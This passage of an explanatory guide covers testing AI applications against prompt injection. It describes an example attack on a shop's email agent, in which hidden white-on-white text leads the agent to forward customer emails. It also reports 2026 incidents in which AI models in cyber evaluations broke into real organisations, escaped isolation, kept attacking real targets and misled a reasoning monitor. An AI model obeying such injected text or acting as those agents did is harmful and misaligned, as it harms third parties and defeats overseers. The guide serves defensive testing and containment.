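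Some defences have held up better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attacks by an adaptive agent on nine set-ups containing secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but ordinary code that checked each reply before delivery let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This is encouraging for the shop, although a filter that looks for "£20" could miss a paraphrase. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a procedure for testing defences that restrict an agent's actions from outside the model, and treats their resistance to strong adaptive attacks as an open question.

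### People against trained attackers

In part of the 2025 study, people collectively succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. The human result came from a contest with more than 500 participants rather than from one person, but Nasr and colleagues still concluded that automated attacks couldn't yet replace people.

GPT-Red is strong evidence against that conclusion. OpenAI trained this attacking model alongside a group of defending models, rewarding the attacker for successful attacks and the defenders for resisting them while finishing their tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that GPT-Red found working attacks in 84% of scenarios recreated from Gray Swan's contest, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. These are OpenAI's own results, for one target model, GPT-5.1. The contestants had also spread their effort unevenly,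 so some scenarios may have received little attention from skilled red-teamers.

OpenAI uses GPT-Red's attacks to both train and test its products. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails against only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. But the model had trained against GPT-Red, so this figure mainly shows that it learned to resist that attacker. According to The Decoder, about 3.8% of a stronger set of injections still succeeded.

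OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally, so other teams have to rely on the adaptive attacks in public tools or commercial services. *GreyZone* (2026) offers a way to compare such services, with 46 attack scenarios in ten applications and independent checks on whether each attack worked. Its first results are two case studies with Promptfoo, which are too few to support a ranking.

### What a fixed set can show

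A fixed set of attacks works well for finding regressions. If the shop sends the same attacks with the same settings and judge to two versions of the assistant, and the newer version fails clearly more often, something has got worse. An adaptive test is less suitable because its attacks differ between runs.

The same set is weak evidence of robustness. Suppose the shop collects 200 attacks in January and 30 of them work. It repairs the assistant, and by June only two work, so the success rate has fallen from 15% to 1%. Then a contest produces 40 new attacks, and eight of them work. The repairs did hold against the January attacks, but the assistant still fails against 20% of the new ones. This can happen without any cheating, because the shop designed its repairs around the attacks it knew.

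A set of attacks needs to be varied as well as recent. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports tests of 15 models with single messages and with longer conversations. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7% of the time with single messages and 24.7% in conversations. For Amazon's Nova Micro, the rates were 64.9% with single messages and 30.9% in conversations. The gap between the two models would have been about 62 percentage points in a test using only single messages, but about six in a test using only conversations.

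Cisco recommends extra review before release if the success rate for the most effective kinds of attack rises by more than three percentage points. Detecting a rise that small reliably takes a large set of attacks. The study averaged about 97 conversations per model. With a true success rate of 25%, two runs of that size on an unchanged model would typically differ by several points through chance alone.

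### Numbering the versions

Each release of an attack set needs a version number and a list of what changed. A reworded prompt, an extra retry or a new judge can change the score, so even small edits need a new version number. The record for each attack should include its source, the date it was added and the systems it has worked on.

When the shop adopts a new version of the set, it should run both versions on both the old and the new assistant. This invented example shows why:

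| | Attack set 4 | Attack set 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Old assistant | 6% | 11% |
| New assistant | 4% | 9% |

The new assistant does better than the old one on both sets, and set 5 is harder than set 4. If the shop had compared only last month's 6% with this month's 9%, it would have wrongly concluded that the assistant had got worse. After this one overlap, the shop can stop running set 4.

Successful attacks from adaptive tests belong in the next version of the set, much as ClusterFuzz keeps the input that caused a crash. Rerunning these attacks takes fewer resources than searching for new ones, so the team can rerun them after every change and save the search for major releases.

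### Retiring attacks that no longer work

Old attacks that no longer work cost money to run and lower the average success rate, which makes the system being tested look safer than it is. If a team adds 300 attacks that never work to 100 that work 12% of the time, its reported success rate falls to 3%.

But failure against one model isn't enough reason to delete an attack. Fang and colleagues ran their 30 attacks against ten models and found one attack that never worked on OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B but succeeded 94% of the time on GPT-5.1. If the shop deleted that attack while using GPT-OSS-120B, it would miss a serious weakness after switching to GPT-5.1.

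Before retiring an attack, the shop should try it on an older model known to be vulnerable. If it fails there too, the code may be broken and need repair. If it works there but has failed on the shop's assistant and several other current models over a few releases, the shop can archive it. The shop should run the archived attacks a few times a year and whenever it changes its model provider. Attacks that once worked on the shop's own assistant should stay in the regular set for as long as the feature they exploited exists, even if they haven't worked for years.

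A team can drop near-copies of an attack sooner. Fifty rewordings of one trick count fifty times in the average, so the team might keep only the three or four that work best.

### Keeping part of the set hidden

Developers use known attacks to improve their models. Wallace and colleagues warn that training on small collections of attacks can teach a model to resist those patterns while leaving it open to others. A test built from the same collection would then overstate the model's resistance to attack. To detect this, testers need attacks that the developers haven't seen.

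Dziemian and colleagues published the software for their benchmark but withheld most of the attacks, and they offer to run the full test on request. The UK and US government AI institutes get all the contest data, while each participating developer gets the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. This helps developers fix faults, but it also lets them see part of the benchmark. By design, the 95 public attacks all worked on an open-weight Qwen model but on none of the closed models in the contest, so anyone who uses them to test one of those closed models should expect a result near zero.

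Hidden attacks are most informative if they are chosen at random. Suppose a maintainer receives 400 new attacks, publishes a random half and hides the rest. At first, the attacks in both halves work about 20% of the time on a certain model. Six months later, the public attacks work 4% of the time and the hidden ones 15%. If the attacks were independent, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than six points, so the developer has probably improved the model mainly against the attacks it could see. If the maintainer had hidden the cleverest attacks instead, the gap might only mean that the hidden attacks were harder to defend against. Variants of one trick should stay in the same half, because otherwise training on a public variant could also fix a hidden one. This leaves fewer independent attacks, so the maintainer would need a bigger gap to be confident.

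A hidden set of attacks becomes a less reliable test the more it is used. If developers can submit a new model every day and see which attacks worked, they can tune the model to the set without reading any of the prompts. The maintainer should limit the number of submissions and report only totals. The provider of a hosted model also receives every prompt during the test, so the maintainer should get the provider's written promise not to train on them.

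When attacks are hidden, outsiders can't check whether they are sensible or whether someone has quietly removed the embarrassing ones. A maintainer can ease both worries by publishing a hash of the hidden file before testing begins. A hash is a short code computed from the file's contents, and any change to the file would change the code. Every few months, the maintainer can publish the oldest hidden attacks with their results and replace them with new ones. Anyone can then check the released file against its hash and read the attacks, although by then the developers can read them too. Storing the hidden attacks in separate batches, each with its own hash, lets the maintainer release one batch without exposing the others.

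## Connecting tests to development and security work

A successful attack is useful only once someone repairs the weakness and checks the repair. In many companies, the person who finds the weakness can't change the software and has to rely on people who have never seen the attack to fix it.

Suppose the shop also gives its staff an agent that can read the support inbox, summarise new messages and send email. A tester writes to the inbox about a late parcel. Below the visible text, the tester adds an instruction in white letters on a white background to forward the ten most recent customer emails to an outside address. When an employee asks the agent for a summary of the morning's messages, it forwards the emails. The tester repeats the attack on a test copy of the inbox, and it works in 14 of 50 tries.

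This is an indirect prompt injection, which Microsoft calls a cross-domain or cross-prompt injection attack (XPIA). In Microsoft's PyRIT manual, the example *Cross-domain Prompt Injection Attack (XPIA) via a website* carries out the same kind of attack with a web page instead of an email.

### Turning the attack into a test

In May 2026, Microsoft released RAMPART, an open-source tool that turns findings like this one into repeatable tests. Microsoft built it on PyRIT. According to the company's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026), PyRIT is for security researchers looking for weaknesses in a finished system, while RAMPART is for engineers still building one. RAMPART tests run in pytest, a common testing program for Python, so the shop's developers can keep them next to their ordinary tests.

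To connect RAMPART to the shop's agent, a developer has to write an adapter, a short piece of code that starts a session with the agent, passes on a request, and returns the reply and a list of the tools the agent used. The developer also writes a "surface", which puts the hostile message in the test inbox before the conversation and removes it afterwards. Microsoft's *Overview* mentions a ready-made surface for OneDrive, the company's file storage service.

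In the test, the developer specifies the hostile message, the employee's harmless request and the event that counts as a successful attack. In a similar example in Microsoft's *Quickstart*, a document tells the agent to send all its data to an address at evil.com. An evaluator, RAMPART's name for a judge, searches the agent's tool calls for an email to that domain.

This works only if the adapter reports the tool calls. If it returns just the agent's text, the evaluator never detects an email, according to Microsoft's *Authoring Tests*. The test would then pass even if the agent sent customers' emails to a stranger. The shop can catch this mistake with a probe, RAMPART's name for a test of something the agent should do. The probe asks the agent to send a harmless email and uses the same evaluator to detect it. If the evaluator misses an email that the agent did send, the shop can't trust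 the attack test either.

### Running it on every change

The shop's continuous integration (CI) system can run the tests whenever a developer changes the agent's prompt, tools or code, and reject the change if a test fails. When a developer gives the agent access to the staff calendar, they can add a test for hostile invitations.

RAMPART can repeat a test and require a minimum share of safe runs, which Microsoft's examples set at 80%. With the three runs in *Quickstart*, all three must be safe, since two out of three is 67%. An agent that obeys the hidden message 28% of the time would pass that test about 37% of the time. With ten runs, two can be unsafe, and the same agent would pass about 44% of the time. An 80% threshold is far too lenient for a test of whether an agent can be made to steal customers' emails, and RAMPART's default, which requires every run to be safe, is a better choice.

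Microsoft's documentation contradicts itself about how the threshold works. *pytest Integration* says that with a threshold of 80%, a test passes if at least 80% of the runs are safe, but a few lines later it says that any unsafe run makes the whole group fail. *CI Integration* has the same contradiction. The shop can find out which rule its version follows by testing a dummy agent that misbehaves in one run out of ten.

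Technical errors can also make a test fail when no attack was detected. If three of ten runs time out and the other seven are safe, only 70% of the runs count as safe and the test fails. But RAMPART excludes errors from the attack success rate, so the summary shows 0%. A developer needs to check for errors before looking for a successful attack.

Thirty tests with ten tries each would cost $405 per change, at the $1.35 per try assumed earlier for an agent. The shop could run the few most serious tests on every change and the rest overnight. It needs the overnight run anyway, because the provider may update a hosted model even when the shop's own code hasn't changed.

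### From a failed test to a person who can fix it

RAMPART saves its results as JSON. According to Microsoft's *Results and Reporting*, each result includes the conversation, the tool calls, what the test injected and where, and a verdict. This shows a developer what happened, but the documented fields don't include a severity, an owner or an identifier that would link today's failure to last week's.

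The shop can write code that receives the results and opens a ticket in its bug tracker. A person should then complete the ticket, as in this invented example:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | MAIL-17 |
| Effect | Agent forwards customers' emails to an outsider |
| What an attacker needs | The support address; an employee then has to ask for a summary |
| Measured rate | 14 of 50 tries (95% interval 17% to 42%) |
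| Affected version | Agent release 31, with the model's dated identifier |
| Owner | Lead developer of the email agent |
| Deadline | Block outside addresses today; permanent fix within two weeks |
| Evidence | Link to the run record |

If forty versions of the hidden message work, the shop should open only one ticket, unless the developers find that the versions need separate fixes.

OWASP's *AI Red Teaming* advises organisations to give each AI system's risks a clear owner. With RAMPART, Microsoft wants engineers to write and run the tests themselves and to treat failures like any other bug. This makes sense because the engineers can change the agent. But they can also lower the pass threshold of a test that is delaying their release, so someone outside the team should approve any change to a threshold.

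### Labels, identifiers and disclosure

The shop can also label the fault with a category from a public list. It falls under LLM01 (prompt injection) in OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications, and under AML.T0051.001 (indirect prompt injection) in MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Like CWE numbers, these labels identify only the type of fault, not the affected product or whether a fix exists.

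Each CVE identifier refers to a single vulnerability, and some already cover faults like the shop's. In June 2025, Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711 for EchoLeak, a flaw in its 365 Copilot assistant. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant leak company data. Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 under CVSS, the standard scoring system.

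EchoLeak suited the CVE system because it affected one company's product and that company could fix it. A model's general tendency to follow instructions in whatever it reads is harder to fit into that system because it isn't confined to one product and may never be fully fixed. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which proposes a reporting system for AI flaws, acknowledges that some machine-learning vulnerabilities have CVEs but finds that existing disclosure arrangements lack precedents for many others.

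Severity scores and file formats also fit only partly. CVSS 3.1 has just two values for attack complexity, low and high, so an attack that works 28% of the time may get the same score as one that always works. RAMPART has no built-in SARIF output, the standard format for code analysers. The shop could write a converter, but would have to choose what to put in the field for the faulty line of code, perhaps the file that sets the agent's permissions.

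If the shop built the agent for its own use, it can fix the permissions without telling anyone, but it should still report the attack to the model's provider because other customers may have similar agents. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) calls for standard AI flaw reports, disclosure programmes that protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and a shared way to send reports to every affected company.

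Coordinating disclosure matters most when one attack works on several providers' models. *FLARE-AI* points to Vultron, a formal model of how vendors, coordinators and affected parties move through the stages of disclosing a shared vulnerability. But a fix may only make the attack less likely to work, so it isn't enough to record that a provider has released one. The disclosure report should include the exact prompts, the model versions, and the number of attempts and successes, so that each provider can measure the attack's success rate on its own model before and after the fix.

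### Choosing a fix

The shop has four main ways to fix the email agent. The delays below are rough guesses for a small company.

| Fix | Who makes it | Delay | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the system prompt | The agent's developers | Hours | New wording gets past it; the agent ignores legitimate requests |
| Filter on incoming emails | Security team or filter supplier | Days | Misses disguised instructions; blocks harmless messages |
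| Tighter tool permissions | The agent's developers, with the support manager's agreement | Days to weeks | Staff lose a useful function, or the rules have a gap |
| Retraining the model | The model's provider | Months, if it agrees | Other behaviour changes too, so the shop has to retest the agent |

The shop should first stop the agent from sending email to any outside address. This may take only one setting, and it blocks the theft by email however the attacker words the message. A warning in the system prompt is even quicker to add, but in the prompt injection tests described earlier, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed.

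Blocking all outside addresses also prevents the agent from answering customers, so the shop needs a better permanent rule. Allowing replies only to people who have written to the support inbox would not be enough on its own, because the attacker has written to it too and could tell the agent to include other customers' emails in its reply. The software also has to restrict which emails the agent can read while it deals with a particular customer, or require an employee to approve each reply.

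Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) says that most agents rely on either a defensive system prompt or a hand-made allowlist, and that neither is deterministic. This is right about prompts, but ordinary code that checks a recipient against an allowlist gives the same answer every time. The article's other criticism, that both defences fail silently, is fairer. In the shop's case, a list of everyone who has written to the inbox would let the attack through without warning. Microsoft's alternative, FIDES, tracks data from untrusted sources and enforces rules about what an agent can do with it.

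A fix can also make the agent less useful. Customers often write things like "please forward this to your returns team", and an agent given a strict warning might refuse. The shop should run a few hundred ordinary messages through the agent before and after the change and count how many it handles correctly. RAMPART's probes can automate part of this check.

Sometimes the best fix is to remove a feature that the agent never needed. Microsoft released a tool called Clarity alongside RAMPART to help developers consider whether features are needed before anyone writes code. Clarity prompts developers to describe what problem they are solving and what could go wrong, and stores their answers with the code.

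### Checking the repair

After the shop tightens the permissions, the original test may keep failing because the evaluator may still count attempts that the mail software blocks. As with blocked refunds, the shop should record attempts and completed actions separately, so it needs a second test that checks whether an email left the test system. RAMPART has an evaluator that can check for such side effects if the adapter reports them. The new test should block a release after a single failure, because the permission rule is supposed to work every time. The shop can keep running the original test to measure how often the model obeys hidden instructions.

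The developers should also try other versions of the attack, such as a message in French or an instruction inside an attachment. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, the founder of Microsoft's AI Red Team, told Help Net Security that the company's incident response team had used RAMPART to generate 100 variants of a reported vulnerability and measure how well each one worked. Engineers then applied fixes and ran the variants again. He said this took hours instead of the weeks Microsoft's experts would have needed.

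This is the company's own claim, and the size of the saving is uncertain. SC Media's *Microsoft releases new AI red teaming tools for developers* gives a smaller saving, with a week's worth of testing cut to hours. Neither account includes how many variants worked before and after the fixes. A faster process is plausible, since software can generate and run variants much faster than people can. The shop could set aside 30 of its own variants for the final check, to avoid a fix that works only against known ones.

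Someone other than the developer who wrote the fix should close the ticket. The shop then adds both tests to the regular set and keeps the ticket, the run records from before and after the fix, the code change and the name of the person who approved it. If the shop accepts some remaining risk, it should also record who made that decision and when they will review it.

### Judging RAMPART and its competitors

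OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0* is a guide for buyers of red-teaming services and automated tools. According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, OWASP recommends looking for reproducible multi-turn tests, human checks of serious findings, and reports that connect technical failures to business harm. It warns against vendors who present stock jailbreaks as their own work, promise complete coverage, or test a model's text output but not an agent's actions. It also recommends tools that support continuous integration (CI), explain how they calculate severity, and keep logs that allow "deterministic replay" of an attack, although nobody can guarantee identical replies from a hosted model.

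RAMPART does well on CI and on checking what agents do. According to Microsoft, its maintainers test evaluators on cases the evaluators should detect and cases they shouldn't, and require automated tests to cover at least 80% of the code. RAMPART is weaker on severity and business harm, which users have to add to its reports. Its only built-in attack type is cross-prompt injection.

RAMPART is also still at an early stage. Its package listing, Microsoft's *RAMPART*, showed only version 0.1.0 on 22 November 2026, six months after the launch. Until version 1.0, even minor releases may break users' tests. Each release requires one exact version of PyRIT, so a team that wants PyRIT's newest attacks may have to wait for a RAMPART release that supports them. Microsoft's *Releasing RAMPART* describes changes in PyRIT as "a common source of regressions", which is a good reason to require an exact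 version but also shows how much RAMPART depends on PyRIT. The shop can reasonably use RAMPART for its email agent if it records the version and keeps the attacks in files that another tool could read.

### What the law requires

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations falls into this group by default. Providers' evaluations must use standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and their technical documentation must describe their internal or external adversarial testing in detail. The Act doesn't set a number of tries, an acceptable success rate or a maximum error rate for the judge.

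The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will also require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify if that is later. The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and whose annual revenue, including affiliates, is above $500 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an analysis by a US law firm, notes that the comparable laws in California and New York don't require independent audits.

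The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The developer must provide all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but can restrict copying and require the auditor to read them on its premises. The auditor's report must describe the methods, the information reviewed, the developer's internal controls and any material failures to comply. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Skipping the audit can cost the developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

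The audit checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements, which include publishing a safety framework and following it. The auditor doesn't have to attack the model or recheck the judge's verdicts, so a developer with an inaccurate judge could pass if its framework sets no standard for judges. The developer must keep the full audit report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years, but the law sets no retention period for the test transcripts. Developers have good reason to keep them anyway. The law also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith, and detailed run records would help a developer show that its statement was reasonable.

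Neither of these duties applies to the shop, because it doesn't train models. Its email agent also falls far outside the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk, which requires a single incident to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. From 2028, the shop can read the published audits of the largest US model developers, but it will still have to test for itself whether a hidden message can make its agent forward customers' emails.

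## Preventing harm from the tests themselves

A test of whether the shop's email agent will forward customers' emails can leak those emails if the attack works. The shop therefore needs a test inbox of invented customer emails and a mail server that delivers nothing outside the test. The attacker's address is safer if its domain ends in ".test" or ".invalid", because internet standards reserve those endings and nobody can register them. Microsoft's sample test for RAMPART instead uses evil.com, an ordinary domain that somebody can own.

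During 2026, several of the largest AI developers discovered that their own tests had reached strangers' computers.

### Tests that broke into real companies

AI developers test whether their models can carry out cyberattacks, often with the usual safeguards switched off. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into a simulated company's computer and find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. Across six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

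Irregular, a security-testing firm, built the environments for the exercises. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but the machines were online because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up. The prompt also didn't limit where the model could look for the flag.

In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 took login details and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it before the registry removed it about an hour later. In the third, an unreleased model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then hadn't noticed anything.

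Other customers of Irregular had similar incidents. According to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular gave a Meta model internet access, and that the model exploited a vulnerability in another company's service. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini got into protected systems at three companies in May. Google said that Gemini caused no damage and stopped once it determined that the companies were real.

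Google hadn't made the incidents public because it thought its safety measures had worked, according to Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests*. This is too generous, since the model stopped only after it had broken in, and it might not stop next time. Anthropic's unreleased model also stopped its attack when it concluded that the target was real, but when Anthropic reran it from points in the same transcript, it usually kept attacking.

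Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces its customers' disclosures to a single test scenario. Irregular's staff had checked the fictional company's name but missed a little-known real domain that matched it. Irregular now plans to recheck names before each run, since someone can register a matching domain after the test is written. But Anthropic's three incidents came from three different scenarios and only one involved a matching name, while blocking internet access would have prevented all three.

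OpenAI's incident was different because the company had tried to isolate the test. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation got around the isolation by exploiting previously unknown flaws in a supporting service. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

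OpenAI already had software that monitored models' written reasoning, but hadn't used it on these evaluations. The company says the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitor using what it had learned from the incident. Alerts also help only if staff act on them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and that the staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects on-call staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm.

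Some tests deliberately give agents internet access. The UK AI Security Institute did so in a cyber test and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to ComplexDiscovery. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities and tried to influence real open-source maintainers. The institute found no resulting harm, and no agent escaped its sandbox. Irregular argues that some tests need the internet to be realistic, because real attackers use it. Tests with internet access depend much more on written limits and on someone watching what the agents do.

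### Containing a test

Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review. It later wrote rules for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Under these rules, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the sandbox has no internet access by default and can connect only to the model's API. The access keys stay outside the sandbox. Testers must verify this configuration before every evaluation.

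The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published similar voluntary advice on 16 October. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* (SI stands for "super intelligence") reports that they recommend a strict list of permitted connections, all routed through a monitored gateway, and a shutdown policy that covers failures of the monitor.

Anthropic tells testers to word the limit on internet use as "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the model does have access, the second wording gives it a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. No wording can replace a network block, though. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 transcript with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead with the attack much less often. But Mythos 5 kept attacking as the evidence that it was on the real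 internet became clearer, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous.

Testers should also check that each exercise has a solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) in the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident. Those tasks made up 93% of the ones agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. Agents may look for forbidden routes when they're stuck, although hard tasks also keep them running longer, which gives them more time to find such routes.

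Monitoring these tests is difficult because the model is supposed to be attacking something. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of runs would produce at least 100 false alarms for each real incident. The model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. The shop should start with a simple rule that flags any connection outside the permitted list, since such a rule doesn't depend on the model's reasoning.

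Credentials need limits of their own in case the network block fails. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, recommends giving every agent its own short-lived credential that covers only what it needs and that the operator can revoke. The shop could set up its email test like this:

| Control | Setting | Check before each run |
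|---|---|---|
| Network | Connections only to the model and the test mail server | Try to open an outside website from inside the sandbox; this must fail |
| Credentials | A key for the test inbox that expires after two hours | Try the key on an empty account outside the test; the server must refuse it |
| Written limits | A list of test accounts, permitted actions and excluded systems | A second person compares the list with the configuration |
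| Live monitor | An alert for any connection or recipient not on the list | Send a harmless message to a forbidden test address; the alert must arrive |
| Stop control | Ends the run and cancels the key | Switch off the monitor; the run must end by itself |

Most of these precautions are necessary only when a chatbot can do more than write text, such as send email, issue refunds or run code.

The shop should save the results of these checks in the run record. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* points out that a testing firm may discover a faulty configuration months later and be unable to tell a customer whether it affected their runs. Affected runs can be hard to find later. Anthropic's first review missed a set of transcripts from machines that also had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched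 about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

The shop also needs a plan for telling anyone its tests harm. It can't simply copy the US agencies' definition of a "control incident", which excludes actions caused by prompt injection, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The shop's email test is a deliberate prompt injection, and a real customer whose emails leaked would need to be told about the leak, whatever caused it.

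### Securing the testing software

A harness often stores credentials for the systems it attacks, along with confidential system prompts and a list of the attacks that worked. Anyone who breaks into the harness can use them to attack the shop's assistant.

AI-Infra-Guard's web interface has no authentication. It comes with a warning, but each user is left to secure it. Requiring a login by default would protect people who never read the warning.

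Related tools have had serious published vulnerabilities. MLflow, a popular program for recording machine-learning experiments, had a flaw (CVE-2023-1177) that let outsiders read files on an affected server without logging in, and these files can include passwords for other systems. Metasploit had a flaw (CVE-2020-7384) that let a malicious Android app file run commands on the computer of a tester who used it as a template.

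An AI harness is at similar risk because it handles output from a system that the tester is trying to make misbehave. If a reply contains a script and the harness copies it unchanged into a web report, the script may run in the browser of anyone who opens the report. A reply can also contain instructions aimed at the judge. The harness should display replies as plain text, run any code they contain only in a sandbox, and give the judge no tools. Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has been moving software that a model's output could compromise into more isolated sandboxes.

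The shop can keep its keys in a separate password store, set a spending limit on each one and remove them from logs automatically. Deciding how long to keep the conversations is harder, because a full record makes a test repeatable but also exposes more if it is stolen. Using invented customers keeps most personal data out of the records. The shop can also encrypt the records, set a date for deleting them, and restrict who can read the successful attacks.

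### Publishing attacks and harmful replies

Some harmful material is public because researchers chose to release it. Chu and colleagues examined the results repository for JailbreakBench, a widely cited jailbreak benchmark, and found 1,803 replies to jailbreak attempts on four models, 940 of them marked as successful. The replies included phishing instructions and defamatory articles, stored as plain text with no warning or access control. Only two of the 31 benchmarks in their study had suitable ethical guidance in the repository, although most of the papers discussed ethics.

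A warning is easy to add and might stop someone from putting the files into a training set by accident, but a criminal will ignore it. It's unclear how much the JailbreakBench replies would help a criminal. The models are old, the judge that counted the 940 successes may have made mistakes, and phishing advice is easy to find elsewhere. A working attack on a current model is more dangerous, because the attacker can use it to request whatever they want.

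Publishing replies has benefits. Gao could compare four judges on the same material because other researchers had released replies with human labels. Without the replies, readers have to trust the paper's success rate, and earlier examples show how unreliable such rates can be. Developers can also use published attacks to train filters and check repairs.

Security researchers have argued about the same trade-off for decades. Metasploit gives everyone working exploits. Its critics say this lets unskilled attackers do things they couldn't do alone, while its supporters reply that skilled criminals have exploits anyway and that public ones let defenders prove that their systems are vulnerable. Fortra sells Cobalt Strike, a program for imitating a long intrusion, only to buyers it has vetted, but criminals, including ransomware gangs, have used pirated copies. In 2023, Fortra, Microsoft and a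 health-sector security group got a US court order against servers running such copies. Fortra said in 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use had fallen by 80% in two years. If this figure is right, restrictions can reduce misuse even after a tool has leaked, but only if someone keeps enforcing them.

Jailbreak prompts are even harder to control, because anyone can copy a paragraph of text. But the provider of a hosted model can add a defence for all its customers at once, so a short delay before publication can prevent a lot of harm. Delay achieves less for open-weight models, since nobody can update copies that people have already downloaded. Attackers can also retrain those copies to stop refusing, so they have less need for a jailbreak.

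Tiered access is a compromise between releasing everything and releasing nothing. If the student with the museum-caption attack found that it still worked on current chatbots, she could divide her material like this:

- Anyone can read the description of the method, the success rates and the judge's verdicts, and run the code with harmless requests, such as one for an invented secret.
- Researchers who identify themselves and agree not to pass the material on can get the harmful replies and the prompts that worked on older models.
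- The affected developers and vetted testers get the prompts that work on current products. After a fix or 90 days, these move to the tier for researchers.

Some testers may not need to hand over their prompts. Google DeepMind (2026) announced a test of a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential benchmarks, which stay inside a cryptographic "box" so that later models can't learn from them.

Someone also has to decide who gets access to restricted attacks. Model developers have an interest in excluding their critics, and strict vetting could shut out students and small companies, including the shop. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* describes related work by a taskforce that RUSI, a British security think tank, set up. Its developers, evaluators and security specialists are working on how to give outside testers secure access to the models themselves. For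 attack material, the maintainer should publish the entry criteria, let rejected applicants appeal to someone outside the company whose model is under attack, and set a release date for each restricted attack when adding it.
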